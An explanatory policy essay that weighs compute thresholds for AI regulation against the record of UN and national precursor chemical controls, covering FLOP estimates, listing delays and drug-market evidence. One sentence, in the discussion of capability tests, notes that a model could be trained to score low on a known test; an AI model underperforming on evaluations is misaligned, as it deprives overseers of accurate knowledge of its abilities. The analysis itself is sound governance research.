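# Compute thresholds for AI oversight, judged against the record of precursor chemical controls

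## What thresholds and control lists do, and how they can fail

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an AI model becomes subject to additional legal duties or restrictions. A US executive order set the first such threshold in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold in 2024.

Governments used control lists and thresholds long before applying them to AI. Since the late 1980s, a United Nations treaty has obliged governments to control precursors, the chemicals used to make another substance, in this case an illegal drug. A separate treaty covers the precursors of chemical weapons. Chemicals named in the tables of such a treaty or law are called listed, or scheduled, chemicals. Some national laws also set a quantity above which a seller has to record or report a sale. Precursor controls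 have produced decades of evidence, including what happened when people switched to unlisted chemicals or kept their orders under the limit. Compute thresholds have existed for only a few years, so the older record is useful for studying how well such rules work over time.

### Why regulators use a proxy

Compute thresholds and chemical control lists both use things that are easy to measure as proxies for a harm that is hard to measure. A customs officer can't tell what a drum of some chemical will do to people in another country next year, but can read the label and weigh the drum, so chemical controls rely on the name and the weight.

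AI regulators have a worse version of the same problem, because they want to know how dangerous a model will be before anyone builds it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international limits on AI training, contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can quantify risk using past accidents and well-understood failures. New AI systems have no such history. But before training starts, a developer does have a plan that fixes roughly how many calculations the computers will perform.

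That number measures risk only indirectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that more training computation tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, that lower loss tends to bring more capability, and that more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and the last also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Other laws also rely on indirect measures. The EU's Digital Services Act identifies "very large" online platforms by their number of users (45 million or more a month) and only then requires an assessment of the risks they pose.

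### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, the number of operations a chip performs per second corresponds to the car's speed.

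For language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the text it learns from. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

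A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would use an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 60% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 6% of the 10^26 threshold in the American order. If the same model were trained on 17 trillion tokens, the estimate would be just over 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware used, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that this share is usually between 20% and 60%. An Nvidia A100 chip at full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At 40% of that speed, 8,000 of these chips would need about ten weeks to train the model in the example.

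The simple formula is accurate enough for most legal purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count that Erben and colleagues report. It also matches an example from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only the active parameters. The harder disputes are over which stages of a model's development to include in the total, and laws differ on this.

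### Duties, bans and two kinds of error

A threshold can either trigger duties for developers who cross it or prohibit anyone from crossing it. The duties can include notifying a regulator, testing the model, protecting it from theft or reporting accidents. The EU's threshold triggers duties, and a developer above it may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Some proposals collected in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* would add a second, higher threshold and forbid training beyond it, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium.

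*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects that second use because compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. This seems right, though it is less convincing to someone who thinks the danger above the threshold is catastrophic and that no better measure will arrive in time.

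How much the choice matters depends on the errors a rule makes. A rule can fail to cover something dangerous (a missed case) or cover something harmless (a needless case). When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised tools of this type can need far less compute than a large language model, so a compute threshold could miss them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) broadly supports governing AI through compute but lists such models among the limits of the approach.

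The American order's separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models of biological sequences probably covers at least one model needlessly. The computer scientist Sara Hooker pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without any clear sign of being more dangerous than its predecessors.

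Lowering a threshold covers some cases that were previously missed, but it also covers more cases needlessly. Raising it does the reverse. Only a better proxy reduces both kinds of error. The balance between them shifts even under a fixed threshold, because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The number covered needlessly will depend on what models of that size can do by then and how well the world has adapted to them.

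If a rule covers a product it didn't need to, the maker has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing under a duty, but loses the whole product under a ban. If the rule misses a product it should have covered, the harm is the same either way, because the rule doesn't apply to that product.

### Four ways a fixed line can fail

A threshold or control list that is sensible when a legislature adopts it can still stop working later. This can happen in four ways, each of which applies to both chemicals and computing.

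People may come to need less of the controlled input. A chemist with a better process gets more product from the same quantity of precursor, and a developer with better methods or data gets more capability from the same number of operations. The latter is called algorithmic efficiency, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes its steady rise as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. As it rises, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold can reach capabilities that once required more.

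Producers may replace a controlled input with another. Drug makers can use an unlisted chemical that does the same job as a listed one. AI developers can use less computation in training and more when the model runs (inference compute), or they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Neither necessarily shows up in a count of the model's own training operations.

A buyer can stay under a quantity limit by splitting one large order into several small ones. The computing counterpart is distributed training, in which machines at several sites carry out one training run. The parallel is loose, because distributing a run does not change its total operations, and a threshold on that total still applies in law. But the regulator may not see the whole run if each site's owner knows only about its own share.

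Finally, the rule may go unenforced. Even with an excellent proxy and a well-placed threshold, a rule can fail because nobody checks compliance, or because the authority lacks the staff or legal power to act on what it finds. This can be mistaken for a badly placed threshold, since dangerous things get through in both cases, and a government that makes that mistake may revise the threshold instead of hiring the inspectors it needs.

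Activity may fall outside a threshold or control list through deliberate evasion or ordinary progress. A trafficker who changes chemicals the month after a new listing is evading the law, but a company that finds a cheaper way to train its next model would have done so without any law. Heim and Koessler therefore treat efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention. Penalties, investigations and rules that add split quantities back together work against evasion but not against ordinary progress, for which the regulator has to move the threshold or add another kind of trigger. Developers have reason to use distillation just to save money, but it may also keep a model under a threshold, so a rule that depends on the developer's intent would be hard to apply to it.

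### The first arguments for and against compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for compute in 2024. They argued that it is the best available first filter, without claiming that it measures risk well, because a first filter has to work early and cheaply. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. With a given set of methods, cutting compute also cuts capability, so a developer cannot get under a threshold without making the model less capable. Compute also tracks cost. Using optimistic rental prices, they estimated that the computing for a training run costs roughly $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, so most universities and small firms would fall below thresholds set at those levels.

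Tests of what a model can do track risk more closely than compute does, but they do badly on these points. They require a finished or half-finished model, they cannot easily prove that a capability is absent, and a developer may be able to train a model to score low on a known test. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to use compute to select models for testing, and the test results to choose safeguards. The Institute for Law and AI took much the same position, calling the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and adding that any law should include a way to update the threshold.

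Hooker argued in the same year that thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. At the time she headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds models and drew on her essay for a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Her central point is that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models, those with up to 13 billion parameters, rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size. This evidence is weaker than it appears because it compares parameters, which are only one factor in the formula for compute. A small model trained on far more text can use as many operations as a large one. Techniques applied after the main training run support her point better. By the estimates she cites, they can improve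 a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while adding little or nothing to the compute that is counted.

Hooker also doubted that anyone could say where a compute threshold should be set. The known regularities, called scaling laws, predict a model's loss much better than they predict when a particular ability will appear, and they are often based on fewer than a hundred models. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Fixed limits suit measures whose relation to risk is stable, such as the blood alcohol level for drivers. For AI, she proposed a threshold that would change each year to cover the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index that combines compute with other measures.

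Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", citing Hooker, but they argue that she misjudged the threshold's purpose, since a filter needs only a rough correlation with risk. This answers her concern about models caught needlessly, which later testing can release, but not her concern about dangerous models that fall below the threshold and so are never tested. Her evidence about small models is mostly about these missed models. The EU's law partly closes this gap by letting the Commission designate individual models regardless of their compute, but someone has to notice the model first.

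They also differed about how fast the link between compute and capability would weaken. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between capability and the compute of the main training run had already weakened. They still recommended a threshold, but only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at a given time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability as the compute needed to reach it falls. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers favoured well-designed compute thresholds, some opposed them altogether, and others would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to the risk.

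## How precursor chemicals are added to control lists, and how long it takes

International control of drug precursors rests on Article 12 of the United Nations (1988) convention against drug trafficking. The convention has 191 states and the European Union as parties, and it lists the controlled chemicals in two tables, Table I and Table II. Article 12 sets no quantity threshold, so a listed chemical is controlled in any amount. National laws can add thresholds. In November 2023, for example, the Russian government defined "significant", "large" and "especially large" amounts of certain precursors, which help determine criminal liability. This example comes from *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), the annual report of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how governments carry out the drug treaties. Because the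 treaty controls only the chemicals it lists, its usefulness depends heavily on how quickly new ones can be added.

### The steps in Article 12

A listing starts with a notification to the UN Secretary-General. Any party to the convention or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) can send one if it has information that a chemical may belong in a table. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Board's 13 members for five-year terms, and they serve independently of governments. The Secretary-General passes the notification to all parties, which can comment and send further evidence.

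INCB then assesses the chemical. To support a listing, it must find that illegal drug makers use the chemical frequently and that their manufacturing causes health or social problems serious enough to warrant international action. It must also consider how much lawful industry depends on the chemical, and how easily lawful users and drug makers could each switch to something else. Its assessment includes a forecast of how listing the chemical in either table would affect lawful use and illegal manufacture.

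The treaty's test of frequent use delays controls on substitute chemicals. Even when a substitute is obvious to chemists, INCB can't make the required finding until illicit drug makers have used it often enough for the authorities to notice. A compute threshold, by contrast, applies without any record of misuse.

The assessment goes to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's main drug policy body, which has 53 member states. INCB's view is decisive on scientific matters, but the members may weigh other factors. Adding a chemical requires the votes of two thirds of all members, or 36. The Secretary-General then communicates the decision to governments, and it takes full effect 180 days later. Any party also has 180 days to ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision, which the Council can confirm or reverse.

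The wait after a vote is longer than 180 days, because the 180 days run from the communication. The UN commission voted to list 18 chemicals on 19 March 2024, and the listings took effect on 3 December, 259 days (eight and a half months) later. Counting back 180 days from 3 December puts the communication on 6 June, about eleven weeks after the vote.

The stage before the vote also takes time. In September 2024 INCB proposed moving one chemical from the main body of Table I into a footnote, to make the table more consistent. The chemical was already controlled and the change was not substantive, but the commission still could not vote until its session in March 2025. If a new chemical also waited six months for a vote, and then 259 days for control to begin, the process would take a little over 14 months, not counting the time needed to collect evidence for a notification.

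### What the two tables require

For chemicals in either table, governments must monitor international trade, working with the companies that make, ship and sell them, and those companies must report suspicious orders. Governments must be able to seize a chemical when there is enough evidence that it is meant for making drugs illegally, and must warn the other countries concerned about suspicious shipments. Invoices, customs papers and shipping documents must state the chemical, the quantity, the exporter and the importer, and companies must keep them for at least two years. The treaty is much looser about trade within a country, where parties take "the measures they deem appropriate", which may include licensing manufacturers and distributors. Medicines and other mixtures are exempt if nobody could easily recover the listed chemical from them.

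For chemicals in Table I, an importing country can also ask for advance notice of shipments. The exporting country must then report, before the goods leave, who is sending the chemical and to whom, how much there is, and when and where it should arrive. This gives the importing country's officials time to check the buyer and object. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked for these notices, which they exchange through an online platform that INCB runs.

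In March 2025 authorities used the platform to stop the diversion of three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor. The chemical was one of the 18 from the 2024 vote, so its listing had been in force for about three months. Before the listing took effect, exporting countries had no treaty duty to announce such a shipment, although some governments voluntarily exchanged notices on unlisted chemicals. Mishra (2026), writing for the UN's news service, reports INCB's estimate that the shipment could have yielded between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl, or between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. When INCB presented the case to the UN commission a year later, it gave only the upper figure, according to unofficial session notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026).

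### The additions since 2014

INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation to the chemical industry, includes a timeline of every precursor that the UN commission has listed since 2014. All of them are used to make either amphetamine-type stimulants, which include amphetamine, methamphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy), or fentanyl and its close relatives.

| Vote | Stimulant precursors added | Fentanyl precursors added | In effect | Total in both tables afterwards |
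|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 2014 | 24 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 2017 | 26 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0 | 2019 | 29 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2020 | 30 |
| March 2022 | 0 | 3 | November 2022 | 33 |
| 19 March 2024 | 16 | 2 | 3 December 2024 | 51 |

The totals in the last column are calculated from INCB's count of 51 chemicals after the 2024 vote. The commission added ten chemicals in its first five votes of the period. It added 18 in the sixth, enlarging the tables by more than half in one day.

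The tables have probably not grown since 2024. CND Blog records that at the commission's session in March 2026, an official of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said 28 stimulant and fentanyl precursors had been listed in just over a decade, which equals the sum of the additions up to 2024. The session placed three drugs under control, and UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) mentions no precursor among them. More proposals may be on the way, since Russia told the session that it had submitted some for both drugs and precursors. INCB, which would have to assess them, told the delegates that a liquidity crisis had prevented it from printing its latest precursors report.

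### When the listing delay begins

The listing delay is the time between a substitute's first reported appearance and the date its control takes effect. The end date is public record, but the start date depends on when governments notice the chemical and whether they report it.

Each year the parties have to tell INCB which unlisted chemicals they have found in illegal drug making and consider significant. Their reports for 2023 were due on 30 June 2024, so a chemical that police found in January 2023 could have taken almost 18 months to reach INCB. Only 81 governments met the deadline. By November, 115 had reported, including 52 that had seized unlisted chemicals. Officials can also share incidents as they happen through INCB's online system, but a substitute may still circulate for some time in a country that reports through neither channel. A chemical may therefore have been in use before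 the year it first appears in INCB's reports, so a listing delay counted from that year will tend to be too short.

Even without a first report, the vote dates give a minimum for the listing delay. If drug makers were already using a chemical when the UN commission voted to control it, the delay was at least the time between the vote and the control taking effect. That was about eight months for the three fentanyl precursors voted on in 2022, and eight and a half months for the chemicals voted on in 2024. Adding six months for notification and assessment brings the minimum to more than a year.

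Argentina completed the whole sequence faster for one chemical. In February 2023, a laboratory of its federal police reported findings on a stimulant precursor that was not in the treaty's tables. The government listed the chemical nine months later, on 24 November. Argentina only had to change its own law and needed no votes from other countries.

Most of the stimulant precursors that the UN commission listed in 2024 have no listing delay to calculate, because nobody had found drug makers using them.

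### Listing related chemicals together

Those chemicals were listed in response to what INCB calls designer precursors, which are close relatives of listed chemicals made specifically to get around the listing. They usually have no recognised lawful use. If the authorities list relatives one at a time, each new listing takes a year or more and leaves the other relatives uncontrolled.

INCB's incident data show that listing chemicals one at a time is badly suited to the problem. Between November 2023 and November 2024, officials shared more than 500 incidents through INCB's online system, involving 147 different chemicals, of which only 18 were under international control. These figures count chemicals, not quantities, so they don't show that most of the supply by weight was unlisted. Some of the other 129 are also common industrial chemicals that would be poor candidates for a treaty table.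 But from 2014 to 2022 the UN commission listed little more than one chemical a year, and at that rate listing all 129 would take over a century.

In March 2022 the commission adopted Resolution 65/3 on unlisted chemicals and designer precursors. INCB cites it when urging governments to list chemicals in groups, so that controls on a precursor also cover close relatives that someone could readily convert into it or use in its place. INCB applied this approach to the treaty itself in 2024, when 16 of the 18 chemicals put to a vote belonged to two such groups. One consisted of a parent chemical and eight of its derivatives, and the other of seven derivatives of a chemical already in Table I. INCB proposed listing the derivatives in footnotes under their parents, and the commission agreed. Both groups were already in heavy use, and INCB's report for 2024 put seizures at almost 56 tonnes for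 one and almost 45 tonnes for the other, counting parents and derivatives together.

This went beyond the wording of the treaty. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanies a proposal for new EU precursor rules, acknowledges that most of the derivatives had never been detected before and so did not meet the treaty's requirement for evidence of use in drug making. All members of the UN commission voted for them anyway. No one has amended Article 12, so the next group listing will also depend on governments overlooking the requirement. A government with an industry to protect could oppose that listing by citing the treaty's test of frequent use, and could appeal to the Economic and Social Council if it lost the vote.

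Nobody had much reason to object to the 2024 groups. None of the 16 chemicals had a known lawful use or a regular trade, so controlling them needlessly did almost no harm. A group that included ingredients of medicines or plastics would be harder to add.

The groups in the treaty are closed lists, so a related chemical that the footnotes do not name remains unlisted. Some governments use broader definitions. China's 2024 listing covers all derivatives of a certain type for three parent chemicals, while the treaty names only some of those derivatives. Canada extended its listing of one fentanyl precursor to that chemical's derivatives and analogues, which brought in a second precursor from the 2024 UN vote without a separate entry. Such definitions can cover chemicals that nobody has made yet, but a company has to work out for itself whether its product is included instead of looking it up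 in a list of names.

In its *EU Statement at CND69 on International Narcotics Control Board, 11 March 2026* (2026), the European Union called the 2024 group listing "a remarkable success" and estimated that criminals had needed nearly two years to find workable alternatives. It gave no supporting data, and it was arguing for more group listings. If the estimate is right, the listing delayed criminals for longer than the UN procedure would need to add a replacement chemical, provided that someone notified the UN of the replacement promptly.

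### From the treaty to national law

A UN decision obliges governments to act, but police and customs officers enforce national law, which governments change at very different speeds. The three fentanyl precursors in the 2022 vote came under international control that November. Argentina listed them a year later, on 24 November 2023. China included them in its 2024 package, and the European Commission dates China's move to group listing to 1 September of that year, which would put China's controls about 22 months behind the international ones.

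The EU's listing of the groups of stimulant precursors added in 2024 applied from 3 June, 76 days after the UN vote and six months before the treaty required it. The European Commission can move this fast because it updates the EU's lists by delegated regulation, a type of law it adopts itself under powers from the European Parliament and the Council.

The EU used the same instrument but took far longer to control nine precursors on which there had been no UN vote. Eight are used to make synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, and one is used to make amphetamine. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), one member state asked for action, and the EU's drugs agency, the EUDA, assessed the chemicals. National experts discussed the proposal in early April 2025. After a last written consultation in December, the Commission adopted the regulation on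 9 February 2026. It was published in late April and applies from 18 September 2026, according to the EUDA (2026). Control therefore starts more than 17 months after the experts met, and seizures had already been rising for years before they met. Kazakhstan had listed one of the nine in January 2024, almost 32 months ahead of the EU.

Member states generally supported the listing and the public consultation drew only two comments, so political resistance does not explain the delay. Lawful use explains part of it. Manufacturers need some of the nine substances to make an antidepressant and a muscle relaxant, and laboratories use all of them as reference samples. Companies that handle them will need licences, secure premises, and import and export permits, so the regulation gives them four months to prepare. The 2024 stimulant groups had no such users, and INCB had already assessed them.

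China can put a listing into force within weeks of announcing it. On 17 June 2026 its drug regulator announced controls on 16 more substances from 1 July (China Daily, *China, US keeping drug control on a steady track*, 2026). These were drugs, not precursors, and the two weeks' notice excludes any time officials spent studying them beforehand. China also has a separate list of precursors that exporters may send to certain countries only with a letter of non-objection. It added 24 chemicals on 1 May 2024, none of them under international control. In November 2025 and May 2026 it issued notices warning companies to comply with the relevant laws, which it can do without changing any list.

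The US Drug Enforcement Administration lists a precursor by rulemaking. It normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, so companies with a lawful use for the chemical can object before control begins, much as they can in the EU. The United States is also among the countries that list families of related precursors.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would separate chemicals with lawful users from those without. It would replace the EU's two existing precursor laws. The Commission told its trading partners that the regulation would also create a category for designer precursors, with specific obligations for companies that handle them.

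## What happened to drug supply after precursors were controlled

A new control makes a drug scarcer only if the drug's makers can't easily get around it. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) lists their options: leave the business, switch to another chemical or method, or get the controlled chemical by smuggling or theft. Switching takes time, and until a new method works well, the drug should be harder to find and more expensive, so people should use less of it.

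Precursors may be a better target than finished drugs. Traffickers treat a lost drug shipment as a cost of business because they "can usually just replace it", as the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins says in an Inter-American Dialogue overview (2026). Methamphetamine looked especially vulnerable to precursor controls because its makers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, cold medicine ingredients that only large industrial plants could produce.

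Researchers have studied the effects of precursor controls by comparing drug markets before and after a control, or places with and without one. Some controls had no measurable effect, while others caused a temporary shortage. Some permanently changed who made the drug, where they made it or what they made it from, whether or not they caused a shortage.

### The American methamphetamine shortage of 1995

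In mid-1995 the US government acted against the suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, and felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

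The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their old levels within 18 months.

Other data support the fall in harm better than the rise in price. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, checked an earlier study of hospital admissions against several national indicators. Emergency department visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31% in the year after the 1995 action, while visits involving other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But the government's quarterly price series showed no increase in 1995. Quarterly averages would reduce the apparent size of a four-month spike, but they seem unlikely to conceal a tripling in price.

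This is still the best-supported case of a precursor control reducing harm. The effect was large, and it was temporary.

### Wholesale controls and retail limits

The 1995 action was one of a series. The drug policy researcher James Cunningham and his colleagues studied 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico in twelve papers, which Giommoni reviewed together. They fitted a statistical model to the monthly figures, allowing for trends and seasons, and tested whether the level shifted when a regulation took effect. In most of the papers, they also checked whether figures for other drugs, such as heroin, shifted at the same time.

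The table gives their results for the American federal controls on methamphetamine precursors up to 2001, as Giommoni reports them. Admissions are hospital admissions in California, except in 2001, when they are voluntary treatment admissions in Texas. Purity is for the continental United States.

| In effect | Main target | Change in admissions | Change in purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Wholesale | −35% | −17 percentage points |
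| 1995 | Wholesale | −48% | −68 percentage points |
| 1996 | Retail | No effect | No effect |
| 1997 | Wholesale | −53% | −29 percentage points |
| 2001 | Retail | No effect | No effect |

All three wholesale controls coincided with large falls, but neither retail control did. But the evidence for 1989 and 1997 is weaker than it looks in the table. The 1989 control took effect during a crackdown on cocaine, and emergency visits for other drugs fell by 25% that year, so something besides the precursor rules may have contributed to the fall. After the 1997 control, Reuter and Caulkins found that positive tests among people under arrest fell in only one of the five cities where methamphetamine use was highest.

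The earliest federal law on precursors covered bulk powder but not tablets, and later laws covered tablets but exempted some consumer packaging. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that each law pushed producers towards precursors that remained unregulated. By the early 2000s, many American laboratories were using ordinary packets of cold medicine.

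Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded by restricting sales of those medicines. They acted at different times, so Dobkin and his colleagues could compare states with and without a law each month. The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%. The total number of laboratories may have fallen by more, because some police forces used the new sales records to find them, which would have raised the share they discovered. After accounting for laboratory size, the researchers estimated that a state's production capacity fell by about a quarter.

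The laws seem to have had little effect on people who used methamphetamine. The average price, $49 a gram, changed by less than $3, and purity rose slightly if it changed at all. The share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive did not fall significantly, and neither did drug arrests. Small laboratories had never supplied most of the market. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that laboratories making less than ten pounds per batch supplied about 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in 2004. Imports from Mexico, which were rising around the time the laws passed, could replace the lost production.

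Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The economists Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a statistical composite of other states and found no effect on methamphetamine prices. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, since production can move elsewhere.

The retail laws therefore had no detectable effect on use, but they shifted production from home laboratories toward large producers. This had some value, because home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste. A compute threshold, by contrast, is meant to burden the largest developers and leave small ones alone.

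Organised groups may also have replaced small producers in the Czech Republic and Canada after precursors were controlled. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear reduction in the market or in non-fatal poisonings after regulation, but more involvement by organised crime and foreign nationals. Canada introduced three sets of controls in 2003 and 2004, and hospital admissions for methamphetamine rose by about 20% after each of the last two. Cunningham's group suggested that sophisticated organisations had replaced small producers. Giommoni is unconvinced, because other research found that the number of Canadian sellers, importers and exporters was growing in those years.

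### Mexico's controls and the change of starting material

Mexico, which by then supplied much of the American market, began cutting its imports of pseudoephedrine in November 2005. In March 2007 it closed a chemical company accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine. Mexico began requiring prescriptions later that year and banned nearly all use of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine in 2008.

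Closing the one company reduced treatment admissions for methamphetamine far more than any of the general rules did. Admissions fell by 11% in Texas and 12% in Mexico after the import cuts, and by 48% and 56% after the closure. The prescription rule had no measurable effect, and after the ban only Mexican admissions fell, by 15%. These events came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. A ban can also achieve less once the main illegal supplier has gone and other producers have started to change their methods.

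*Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) used the DEA's records of drug samples from January 2000 to April 2011 to track a less potent type of methamphetamine associated with a different starting material. Its share of methamphetamine samples rose from about 4% before the controls to about 37% in 2010. The most potent type declined sharply, then partly recovered in the western states but barely recovered in the centre and south.

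Giommoni notes that this study counts Mexico's controls from January 2005, when the government decided to tighten them, while two others by the same group count from November 2005, when imports began to fall. Researchers can find an effect more easily if they can choose the date after seeing the data, and he recommends that future studies register their methods in advance. The rise from 4% to 37% is too large to depend on a ten-month difference in the start date.

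The shortage ended even though the old starting material did not fully return. Counselor, a magazine for addiction professionals, reports that methamphetamine purity rose from 39% in 2007 to 88% in 2011, while the price of a pure gram fell from $290 to less than $90. A pure sample can still contain the weaker type of methamphetamine, so higher purity does not necessarily mean higher potency, but the fall in price suggests that the drug was no longer scarce.

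That makes one of the strongest claims for precursor controls hard to accept in full. *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (2016), another paper from Cunningham's group, used a national survey with about 723,000 respondents between 2002 and 2014. It found that the number of people who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by about 494,000, or 35%, when Mexico closed the company, and recovered only partly, if at all, from 2013 on. The closure may well explain the initial fall, but it is a much less convincing explanation for low use in 2012, when methamphetamine was cheap and pure again.

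The same paper makes an even larger claim about cocaine. It reports that after December 2006, when the United States began to control a chemical used to process the drug, the number of past-year users fell by about 1.9 million, or 32%, and had not recovered by the end of 2014. Caulkins has said that the research is either the most important drug policy work of the century or wrong.

Giommoni gives two good reasons to doubt that the chemical control was responsible. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, yet the effect appeared at once. Colombia had also changed its strategy in 2006, from destroying crops to targeting trafficking and processing. Between then and 2009, its cocaine seizures rose by 60% and the number of laboratories it shut down rose by 26%. Cocaine use did fall and stay down, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the control caused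 this.

The evidence from Mexico suggests a temporary shortage of methamphetamine and a lasting change in how producers made it. The new methods left them less dependent on the chemicals that governments controlled.

### Fentanyl after China's 2019 ban

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, spread through the American drug market from about 2014. At first most of it came directly from China as a finished drug, and buyers could often get close chemical relatives as well. In 2019 China controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class.

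The ban largely ended China's role as a direct supplier of fentanyl, but the supply continued. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, describes how the trade moved to precursors, which Chinese firms and brokers sold to criminal groups making fentanyl abroad, mainly in Mexico. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) puts overdose deaths from all drugs at 92,000 in 2020 and 111,000 in the year to mid-2023, when 70% involved fentanyl. The ban was followed by a lasting change in who made the drug and where, but no visible fall in the harm it caused, though deaths might have risen faster without the ban.

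A ban on a whole class of drugs had not covered the chemicals used to make them, so governments then had to control those precursors, and producers again had alternatives. The UN commission kept adding fentanyl precursors to its tables as producers turned to chemicals outside them. China's controls on the two precursors from the 2024 vote took effect on 20 July 2025, more than seven months after the international controls. The chemicals used to make the drugs, or close relatives of them, also had lawful uses in medicines, plastics and farming. Liu points out that China's new listings prove only that it can change its rules. Evidence of whether they reduced supply would have to come from refused exports, seizures and prosecutions, about which much less is public.

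### The fall in fentanyl deaths since 2023

Fentanyl deaths began to fall in mid-2023. Deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, most of which involve fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. The provisional count for 2025 is 37,393.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter, Caulkins and three colleagues proposed that a major disruption of supply had caused much of the fall in deaths. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit. Reuter told PolitiFact that the purity of fentanyl the DEA seized began to decline at around the time deaths did. According to the Partnership to End Addiction, Reddit users increasingly wrote of a "drought".

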